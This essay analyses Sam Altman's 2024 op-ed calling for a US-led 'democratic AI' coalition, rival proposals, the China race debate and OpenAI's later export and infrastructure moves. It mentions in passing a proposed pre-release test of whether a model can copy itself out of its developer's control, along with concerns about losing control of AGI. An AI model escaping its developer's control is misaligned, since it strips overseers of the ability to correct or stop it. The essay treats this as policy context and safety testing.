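# Sam Altman's 2024 proposal for a US-led coalition on AI

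## What did Altman propose in July 2024, and what had he said before?

On 25 July 2024, The Washington Post published Sam Altman's *Who will control the future of AI?*, an opinion article of about a thousand words. Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. He wrote that the world had to choose between only two kinds of artificial intelligence. Under what he called democratic AI, the United States and its allies lead the technology and spread its benefits widely. Under authoritarian AI, regimes use it to keep and extend their power. Altman asked the United States to lead a coalition of "like-minded countries" so that the democratic kind would prevail, and he listed four things that American government and industry would have to get right.

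Altman had previewed the article in a phone call with Axios the day before. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, he said he was grateful for what the White House and Congress had begun, but added, "I don't think we're seeing the level of seriousness that this warrants." He said state governments also had to do more about data centres, power, water and manufacturing. The presidential election was a little over three months away, and Joe Biden had left the race three days before the call. When Axios asked how much the result mattered, Altman said that OpenAI would work with whoever won, and that the next president would have to make "very substantial decisions" about the rollout of AI.

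### Altman's position in 2023 and early 2024

Fourteen months earlier, Altman had put regulating companies like his own first. When he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked him for two or three concrete rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by outside experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to set the threshold for licensing. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of compute behind a model, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run it. But he preferred a threshold based on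 what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

He also told the senators that national rules would not be enough. The United States should "lead here and do things first", but something global had to follow, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, as a precedent. He thought the idea was workable because few firms make competitive AI chips and the US government has power over them. Senator Lindsey Graham objected that no world organisation would get this right without dealing with China. Altman replied that the controls must have global effect but that the body "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", an early form of the coalition idea he proposed in 2024.

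Later that month Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, signed OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post about future AI systems far beyond human ability. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for such systems. An international authority would inspect systems above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits of them, test their compliance with safety standards and restrict their deployment. They also suggested a yearly limit on growth in the capability of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Companies could first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose it. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

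In June 2023, Altman spoke of China as more than a rival, telling a Beijing conference by video link that it should play a key role in shaping AI safety rules, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023). He was still recommending a body like the IAEA at a summit in Dubai in February 2024, Global News reported in *‘Societal misalignments’ could make AI dangerous, OpenAI CEO warns*.

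Altman was using the term US-led coalition by 7 May 2024. In an online conversation at Brookings, a Washington think tank, he said he would like such a coalition, "but a fairly broadly inclusive one" (*Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI*, 2024). He did not think it would work if only the United States built AI data centres. In the coalition he described, other countries would build their own, the United States would keep some influence over the result, and everyone would accept "rules of the club" to guard against the most catastrophic harms. He said this was his personal view and repeated several times that he was no expert. He also said that OpenAI debated "all the time", and had not settled, how to side with the United States and its allies while making its technology benefit all of humanity, including people living under governments it disagrees with. He did not mention this conflict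 in the op-ed eleven weeks later.

### O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace"

Cullen O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, had published a much fuller plan for an allied coalition on the legal site Lawfare on 10 July, two weeks before Altman's article. Its title, *Chips for Peace* (2024), echoes "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. That speech helped lead to the creation of the IAEA.

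Members of O'Keefe's coalition would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, with rules aimed narrowly at risks of global catastrophe. They would also commit to sharing the benefits of safe systems, especially with members in the global south, and to acting together to stop non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk systems. He intended the shared benefits to compensate countries for the burden of regulation, and the controls on non-members to keep any country from gaining by staying out.

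The leverage in O'Keefe's plan comes from hardware. He says the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and models. Altman does not cite O'Keefe, and he was writing a newspaper column while O'Keefe was writing a policy design. But O'Keefe had to say how a coalition would function, so his plan is a good check on what Altman's would need.

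### The four measures

Altman's first proposal was that American AI companies work with the government to develop better cyberdefences and safer data centres as quickly as possible, so that hackers could not steal training data or model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in files, according to an OpenAI passage that The Decoder quoted in *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without having paid to train it. Altman expected AI itself to help by making it easier for human analysts to spot attacks.

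Altman's stated aim was to keep the coalition ahead. At Brookings he had given a different reason to fear theft, that a breach could negate much of the work of making a model safe. O'Keefe treated weights almost as a controlled material and would have imposed security standards on every party that holds a frontier model. Altman wrote of what companies "need to" do but proposed no such obligation.

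Altman urged American policymakers to use public-private partnerships to build "significantly larger quantities" of data centres and power plants. He argued that the early laying of fibre-optic and coaxial cable had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades, and that data centres and power plants would do the same for AI. He said they would give US firms the compute to widen access to AI and create jobs across the country. He also called for substantial investment in the next generation of AI researchers and engineers.

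Altman explained some of his thinking in the Brookings conversation. He was by then fairly content with progress on chips, but he thought supplying the energy to power them looked "super hard", as did building data centres. He hoped that private money would cover most of the cost, though he did not object to the government paying for compute as a public good. In either case, he saw permits and supply chains as the government's responsibility. OpenAI used a lot of compute, so it stood to gain directly from all of this.

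Altman uses the term "commercial diplomacy" for US rules on which AI technology and investment may go to which countries, rules also meant to draw those countries into the coalition. In 2022 the Biden administration had already introduced sweeping export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad, to keep high-end chips from China. Altman asked Washington to clarify how it would apply such controls, and its rules on foreign investment, to the data centres that many countries were racing to build within their borders. The rules would determine which chips, training data and code those data centres could hold. He thought some of this material might be too sensitive to leave the United States.

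This bargain depends on scarcity. Other countries want American AI, so the United States can ask for something in return. As a different kind of inducement, Altman wanted "open-sourced models" to be readily available to developers in coalition countries. Anyone can download and run the weights of such models, more exactly called open-weight models. That includes developers in China, so free models cannot reward membership the way chips can. They would have to benefit the coalition through influence, by getting foreign developers to build on American models instead of Chinese ones. This reading fits Altman's remark that the contest is also about "exporting the values that the technology upholds". It is harder to reconcile with his demand for closely guarded weights, unless the open models are weaker than the guarded ones, and he did not say whether they would be.

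The last of the four measures concerns norms for developing and deploying AI, "with a particular focus on safety". Altman did not specify who would set these norms beyond "we". He wanted a role for the global south and other nations that had missed out on earlier waves of technology, and he accepted that the work would require an ongoing dialogue with China, which would remain outside the coalition. At Brookings he had been more specific about the subject of such talks, saying he hoped to reach an agreement with Beijing on the highest-level safety issues because both governments want to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

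### Three models for an international body

Altman had recommended something like the IAEA for more than a year, but in July 2024 he called it "just one potential model" and named two others. The three differ greatly in what they could force anyone to do.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its right to inspect comes from agreements with individual states, mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Inspectors verify the material states have declared, and they may visit other places in states that have accepted an additional protocol. If a government refuses, the agency's board can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw technical help and suspend membership rights. It cannot bind a country that never signed. India and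 Pakistan stayed out of the treaty and built bombs, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The agency doesn't license reactors either. It publishes safety standards, and national regulators decide whether to follow them. The authority that Altman and his colleagues sketched in 2023, with power to restrict how widely a company deploys a system, would have been stronger than the real IAEA. O'Keefe, who borrowed from the same precedent, thought states would be too protective of their sovereignty to accept direct international regulation of their AI industries. He proposed common standards that each member would write into its own law, with inspections by the central organisation and reviews by fellow members. He also warned that the comparison is loose. Chips take the place of enriched uranium in his scheme, but they have far more harmless uses, and nuclear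 inspection took decades to develop.

Altman's second model starts from the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed early in 2024. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When Altman wrote, these institutes depended on companies to share models voluntarily, and none of the three could block a release. Linking them would have pooled expertise without creating any power to compel. The incentive would instead come from an investment fund, which Altman suggested countries "committed to abiding by democratic AI protocols" could draw on to expand their own compute.

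Such a fund faces a problem that O'Keefe had described two weeks earlier. A country might take the shared assets, then leave the agreement and keep them. A subsidised data centre, for example, would remain in the country that left. O'Keefe concluded that benefits must be generous enough to attract members and robust to their defection, but he offered no finished design that does both. Access to models that run elsewhere is easier to withdraw than hardware, which may be a reason to prefer it, but it would not give countries the domestic capacity that Altman's fund was meant to provide.

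The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is the third model and the least like a regulator. It is a California nonprofit, founded in 1998 at the US government's urging, that coordinates the system of domain names that browsers use to find websites. The US Commerce Department supervised it until 2016. Altman described its mission as maximising access to the internet in support of a democratic global community. Its formal mission is narrower than that, and is to keep the internet's system of unique identifiers stable and secure.

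ICANN enforces its rules through contracts with the companies that sell or run domains such as .com, which can lose their accreditation or their contract if they break the terms. It does not police what websites publish, and it has no authority over governments. When Ukraine asked it in 2022 to revoke Russia's .ru domain, ICANN declined and said that its role was to keep the internet working. Companies accept these contracts because nearly everyone relies on the same central directory of names, and a domain missing from it is of little use. AI has no such directory, and a trained model runs on whatever machine holds its weights, whether or not any standards body has approved it.

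Neither the IAEA nor ICANN selects countries by their political system. China and Russia belong to the IAEA and take part in ICANN's committee of governments. Only the institutes with their fund would operate as a group of like-minded countries, so that model most closely matches the coalition in the rest of the article. The IAEA and ICANN models better suit the dialogue with China.

### What Altman left open

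Altman gave no list of members and no test for joining. "Allied nations", "like-minded countries" and countries that keep "democratic AI protocols" are three different groups, and he did not say what the protocols would contain or who would write them. The difference matters for countries like the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies and a close partner of the United States. It would probably pass a test of alignment with Washington but would fail a test of democracy. In February 2024 Altman had told its AI minister that the country could serve as the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI and later lead the way on global rules, as Newman reported in *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI* (2024). O'Keefe also hesitated over membership. He wanted it open to most states that would keep the rules, and he thought the coalition might have to admit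 China if China built its own chip industry.

Altman did not say what would happen to a member that broke its commitments. Export controls could serve as a punishment, but he discussed them only as something to clarify and as a way to recruit members. The article gives no cost for the power plants or the fund, and he did not say which countries would pay into the fund. O'Keefe had no budget either, but did list money among the unsolved problems and noted that arms-control bodies have long been short of it.

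The largest change from 2023 is in what Altman asked of AI companies. The op-ed does not contain the words licence, audit or inspection, and the one task he gave specifically to AI firms, better security, is also in their commercial interest. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, found the policy prescriptions more detailed than his earlier ones but saw an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman may have left those measures out for lack of space, since a newspaper column is short and he did mention safety norms. He still favoured regulation in May, when he said at Brookings that he would love to see a framework of safety tests for powerful models, with "some sort of regime" for any that proved capable of serious harm.

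## Is the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI a real one?

Altman's four measures rest on an argument that he made quickly, mostly in the opening paragraphs of the op-ed. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Whoever leads in AI will largely decide how the world uses it.
2. Authoritarian governments would use a lead to do harm. They would keep AI's benefits in science, health and education under tight control to secure their own power. They would make American and other companies hand over user data, spy on their citizens in new ways and build cyberweapons.
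3. The United States is ahead, but authoritarian governments will spend "enormous amounts of money" to overtake it.
4. "There is no third option" besides democratic and authoritarian AI.
5. Therefore the United States must lead a coalition that keeps democratic AI ahead.

The argument depends mostly on step 1, which Altman hardly defended. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would "become the ruler of the world", and China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. These are evidence of what rival governments hope for, but not of what a lead would give them or how long it would have to last.

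### Amodei's version of the argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, made a much fuller case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He predicted that AI would improve health almost by its nature, but he saw "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace. He thought AI would probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats depend on, so democracies could not simply wait for the technology to work in their favour.

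His answer was an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply chain, scale up AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" while offering the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until even the worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing.

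Amodei thus supported step 1 by arguing that a lead can become military superiority and then bargaining power. Even a temporary lead might be enough if the coalition used it in time. He also softened step 4, because his coalition would eventually include almost everyone. But he proposed something much more aggressive than Altman, whose four measures did not include military superiority. Amodei called the entente his "current guess" and thought liberal democracy was perhaps not even likely to triumph.

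### How big is the American lead?

Step 3 has held up well. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state-owned China Daily gave a figure of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), though it may come from a different index. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

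A difference of a few points on a set of tests does not correspond to any known difference in economic or military power, and the tests cover only models that companies have released. Still, the trend is clear and does not depend on one company. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model programs by itself. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot showed Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks". US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, that this was not the only explanation for Chinese progress. Chinese labs have also become more efficient because they have less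 compute.

Altman was right that the lead was fragile, but its fragility weakens his explanation for it. He wrote that democratic AI was ahead because the American political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics. This seems less convincing now that companies under a very different system are only months behind. Chinese developers also give away the weights of their best models, which counts slightly against step 2. Altman could reasonably answer that a company in second place gives its product away to win users and might stop if it took the lead, and that he was writing about governments, not start-ups.

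The narrow gap matters most for step 1. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese labs to follow closely even if American labs reach superintelligence first, much as the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. On this view, being first would be worth little unless it gave an immediate and decisive advantage. Amodei's entente needs an advantage close to that. Otherwise, the coalition would have only a few months to bargain.

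### Altman's motives

People who replied to the op-ed in 2024 mostly attacked Altman's motives and omissions. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for safety laws, issued *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* the day the op-ed appeared. In it, the group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but called the safety component "vaporware", a word for software that a company announces but never delivers. He said Altman wanted no immediate regulation, only investment that would benefit his business and, at some distant date, an international organisation. In October, the group added in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) that Altman had impressed Congress in 2023 by asking for regulation but was now asking for public subsidies.

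GZERO Media read the op-ed as asking Washington to let the industry regulate itself. It quoted Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", as every emerging technology sector does when it wants government money. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell noticed that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI but not about OpenAI taking that data from the people who created it.

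The suspicion has some history. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up, according to a New Yorker report retold in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

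An argument can be sound even when the person making it stands to profit, and people with no models to sell have also accepted this one. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). I think Altman's financial stake is a stronger reason to doubt his measures than his premises. O'Keefe also wanted an allied coalition with an edge over its rivals, but he concluded that its members must regulate their own frontier AI. Steps 1 to 4 don't explain why Altman's version places no binding duty on companies like his.

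### Would a race make everyone less safe?

The more serious objections belong to a wider debate about racing to build AI, and most people who raise them are answering Amodei or the US government. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, replied to Amodei within days in *The Hopium Wars*. Tegmark believed companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control the first AGI, both sides lose no matter who builds it. He called this a "suicide race" and thought a Western push would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, with both sides cutting corners on safety.

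Tegmark also proposed a third option, though Altman had said there was none. Countries would go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and which helps with specific goals. Each government would set safety standards in its own interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety, as the makers of jet engines must. Once the United States and China each had such rules, they would share an interest in pressing other countries to adopt them. The plan depends on regulators being able to tell tools from AGI, which is hard when companies sell general-purpose models. It also requires each government to trust that the other is enforcing its rules.

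A reader commenting on Tegmark's essay thought the disagreement came down to whether losing control of AI or living under permanent authoritarianism is the greater danger. The reader guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody intervened, well above his estimate of catastrophe from AI itself. Someone with those estimates might race even while agreeing with much of what Tegmark says about control.

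*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues, without choosing between such estimates, that racing is a mistake even if the assumptions behind it are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. If the rival can steal the technology instead, it keeps pace and racing gains no advantage. The advantage would also be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which is when its developers would have the least time to learn to control it.

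They concede that a government might still choose to build. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it should go ahead. But once the risks of war and of upheaval at home count as well, Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer that nobody built it. They give illustrative payoffs for this situation, shown here with the American payoff first:

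| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is the better choice only if the other side races. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a country would do best by racing whatever its rival did. The numbers, and therefore the threshold, are invented, but the table shows that the two sides are really arguing about whether each government can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful to me if companies develop both in the same data centres.

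Rendall and colleagues cite Altman's op-ed among the texts that call for a US-led push to superintelligence. This overstates his proposal, because he asked for a lead in AI generally, and they say that a country can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. They also see reasons to doubt that a race would end in preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival over its data centres is hard to imagine. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out such a war, especially if one side's AI were visibly improving at great speed.

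All of this assumes that China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has called the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Transformer, drawing on a paper he co-wrote, points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government has not centralized the country's compute, as a state AGI project would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

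A defender of Altman can reply that intentions change faster than data centres get built, and that Chinese companies have nearly caught up regardless of official plans. This is a good reason to prepare for a Chinese push, but a weaker reason to announce an American one, which might persuade Beijing to start. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies petitioned Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control, as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition.

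### The outcomes Altman left out

Each of Altman's two options specifies both who leads in AI and who benefits from it. He did not consider that the United States could lead while a few people keep most of the power.

Katzke and Futerman think that outcome likely if the race is for superintelligence. A company, project leader or security agency that controlled a system able to defeat other armies would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, making a coup far easier. Courts and elections would then depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge. A government racing in secret would have little time for public oversight.

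Amodei partly accepts the point. He wrote in 2024 that even if the coalition won, the fight between democracy and autocracy within each country would remain unsettled. According to The Decoder, he argued in a 2026 essay that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A writer in Current Affairs found this naive, given who commands the American military, and accused Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

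Altman's best defence is that democracies have ways of correcting themselves that autocracies lack. An American company can face a lawsuit or a hostile Congress, and voters can replace a president. If some country must lead, it seems better to have one where this is possible. I find that a persuasive reason to prefer American leadership to Chinese, but it assumes that those checks will survive the technology, which Katzke and Futerman doubt. And if humans lose control of AI altogether, the developer's nationality would hardly matter.

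Many governments do not want to pick a side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the "swing states" of AI governance, describes a fragmented system in which rules overlap and many countries have too little representation. Open-weight models make it easier to avoid joining either side. A government can run a Chinese model on its own machines and still buy American services, without adopting either country's political system.

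### Can the United States beat China and negotiate with it?

Altman wanted the coalition to stay ahead of China and also to keep talking to it. Rivals can do both, because they can share an interest in avoiding catastrophe without agreeing on much else. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for decades while they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons.

How well a US lead fits with the dialogue Altman asked for depends on what the lead is for. If American companies want to sell better products, China loses some business but can still sign a safety agreement. If the coalition wants enough military superiority to make its adversaries give up, as Amodei proposed, China has good reason to suspect that a safety agreement is meant to hold it back. The military version of the argument best explains why a lead matters, but it is also the hardest to combine with dialogue.

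Race language already makes such talks harder for people in China who want them. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails, Transformer reported. The two governments were still considering official talks on AI in 2026, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead. He had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

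## What did OpenAI do about security, infrastructure and exports?

In January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the White House, OpenAI expanded the op-ed's first three measures into a policy paper, *AI in America* (2025). The paper also sets out three principles that define democratic AI, which Altman had described only by who leads it and who benefits. Markets should be free and competitive. Developers and users should be free to direct AI tools as they see fit, provided they follow safety standards and answer for what they do. Governments should not use AI "to amass power and control their citizens" or to coerce other states. The definition does not mention elections, an omission that became important when OpenAI began choosing foreign partners.

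### Protecting models from theft and copying

Altman had asked AI companies to work with the government on better defences, but in its January paper OpenAI mostly listed ways the government could help the companies. Agencies would brief them on threats, teach them how to protect their intellectual property and give them access to classified computing clusters for security tests. Companies that volunteered their models for testing would also get relief from state laws covering the same risks.

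OpenAI was wary of export rules for model weights. In March, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote in a submission on the White House's planned AI Action Plan that controls on weights, "if any", should leave room for American models to beat Chinese ones abroad. His detailed security requirements applied only to data centres in other countries.

Even perfect security for a model's weights would not stop distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer needs only the text that any customer receives. The stronger model's owner can check who its customers are, block suspicious accounts or reveal less of the model's reasoning, but these steps also inconvenience honest users.

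On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competitors in their terms of use. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the op-ed's security measure targeted the wrong kind of copying. Selling American AI more widely also gives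 copiers more accounts to use.

### Electricity and Stargate

OpenAI's infrastructure requests grew more specific and more expensive. In January 2025 it said that private markets might not pay for everything AI needed and proposed "federal backstops", in which the government would promise to buy some of the output and reduce the risk to lenders. In March Lehane added tax credits, loans and priority orders for gas turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industrial supplies.

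In January 2025, Altman joined Trump and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank to announce Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in American AI infrastructure. He described the project to the Senate Commerce Committee in May (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). By October, according to a second White House submission by Lehane (2025), OpenAI had announced six American sites with nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. One gigawatt is roughly enough to power a small American city. OpenAI's plans for the next five years would require about a fifth of the country's existing workers in some skilled trades.

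Most of the October submission is about electricity. China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW, a difference Lehane called the "electron gap". He asked for a national target of 100 GW a year, about twice what the United States added in 2024. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) puts the American share of global growth at 12 percent. If that refers to new capacity, it seems to be a mistake, because 51 GW is 12 percent of China's 429 GW and would be under 11 percent of the world total even if no other country had built anything. The mistake understates OpenAI's case. A larger weakness in the comparison is that China has about four times as many people as the United States and needs new power for much besides AI. The figures do show that China can build quickly, which was Altman's worry in 2024.

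Federal policy moved in the direction OpenAI wanted. Lehane praised the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan for recognising that the American lead depends on energy. He also welcomed an Energy Department proposal for standard national rules on connecting very large users to the grid. The administration had extended a tax credit for chip factories, and OpenAI asked for the credit to cover AI data centres as well.

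The op-ed had presented data centres to local people only as a source of jobs. By 2026 OpenAI had to persuade the people who live near them. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) promised to pay its own way on energy so that its operations would not raise electricity prices. It also supported special tariffs that charge data centres for the extra costs they create, and rules requiring them to disclose their water and electricity use. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) reports that in November, days after the midterm elections, the company promised to change how it builds.

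### Which countries could buy American AI?

Altman had asked for clear rules on exports. The Biden administration issued some in January 2025, in what became known as the AI diffusion rule. It let a small group of close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries and barred China and other adversaries. In March Lehane asked the Trump administration to keep the three tiers but change who belonged in them:

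| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Allies, and countries committed to democratic AI with a low risk of chips leaking | No national cap on compute, but security rules for data centres |
| II | Countries with a history of letting controlled chips or technology reach Tier III | Chips for buyers that meet Tier I rules and add further safeguards |
| III | China, a few countries aligned with it, and any country under a US arms embargo | No American AI systems, and strict controls on chips |

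Countries could count as committed to democratic AI if they used AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens". The US government would set out the principles. The test is how a country uses AI, so a monarchy could pass. Data centres in Tier I would also have to protect model weights and stay under the control of companies based in Tier I. They could not use Huawei's chips or do military or intelligence work for Tier III countries or human rights violators.

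The scheme had no tier for a country that had never leaked a chip, was not aligned with China and declined to commit to democratic AI. Lehane was thinking mainly about market share. He called the world outside China and its allies the "Total Addressable Market", a business term for everyone who might buy a product, and wanted as many countries as possible to build on American technology.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule. This would remove the caps, as OpenAI wanted, but also the tiers, which OpenAI had wanted to use to test countries' commitment to democratic AI. According to Red Hot Cyber, the AI Action Plan then made it a national aim to export American AI to allies so that they would not depend on rival suppliers. OpenAI had asked for much the same, but so had others, and these events don't show that the op-ed changed anyone's mind. Executives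 from Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD argued for wide adoption of American technology at the hearing where Altman testified. Senator Ted Cruz said there that he and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had both urged Biden not to adopt the rule, according to Tech Policy Press.

### OpenAI for Countries and the gpt-oss models

Altman told the senators that he wanted other countries to use American models and "be in our orbit". The day before, OpenAI had launched a programme for this called OpenAI for Countries. In Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), Lehane explained it in almost the op-ed's words, saying the world would "have to choose between democratic AI and autocratic" AI. OpenAI would help governments build data centres, offer their citizens a customised ChatGPT and help raise a national start-up fund. It aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

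Under OpenAI's programme, partner countries would get help with their own data centres and, in return, invest in Stargate, helping to pay for American ones. This partly reverses the bargain in Altman's op-ed, which suggested an international fund to help countries that kept democratic AI protocols expand their compute. Altman had described commercial diplomacy as government policy, but it became partly a line of business for OpenAI, which coordinates it with Washington.

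OpenAI also acted on the op-ed's promise of open models. In August 2025 it released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Two days later it released GPT-5, a stronger model, without sharing the weights. The releases show how the coalition could share models freely while guarding its best ones, which Altman had left unexplained in 2024.

### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates was the first partner in OpenAI for Countries. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and Emirati governments unveiled a 10-square-mile, 5 GW campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, larger than any other outside the United States. The terms appear in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus, and American companies would help operate it. The UAE would take strict measures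 to keep the technology from leaking. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the compute, and the two governments would strengthen checks on those companies' customers.

A week later, OpenAI announced its own part in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which describes a 1 GW cluster built with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE would make ChatGPT available nationwide and invest in Stargate's American sites. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the Emiratis would fund American infrastructure "at least as large and powerful" as their own, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) that the first phase would cost $30 billion and that the UAE had agreed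 to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for chips.

A rich country accepted conditions to get scarce American technology, which is close to the exchange Altman had in mind. Its break with China may be incomplete, though. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations expects Chinese AI systems already used in Emirati surveillance to remain for years, according to MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism*.

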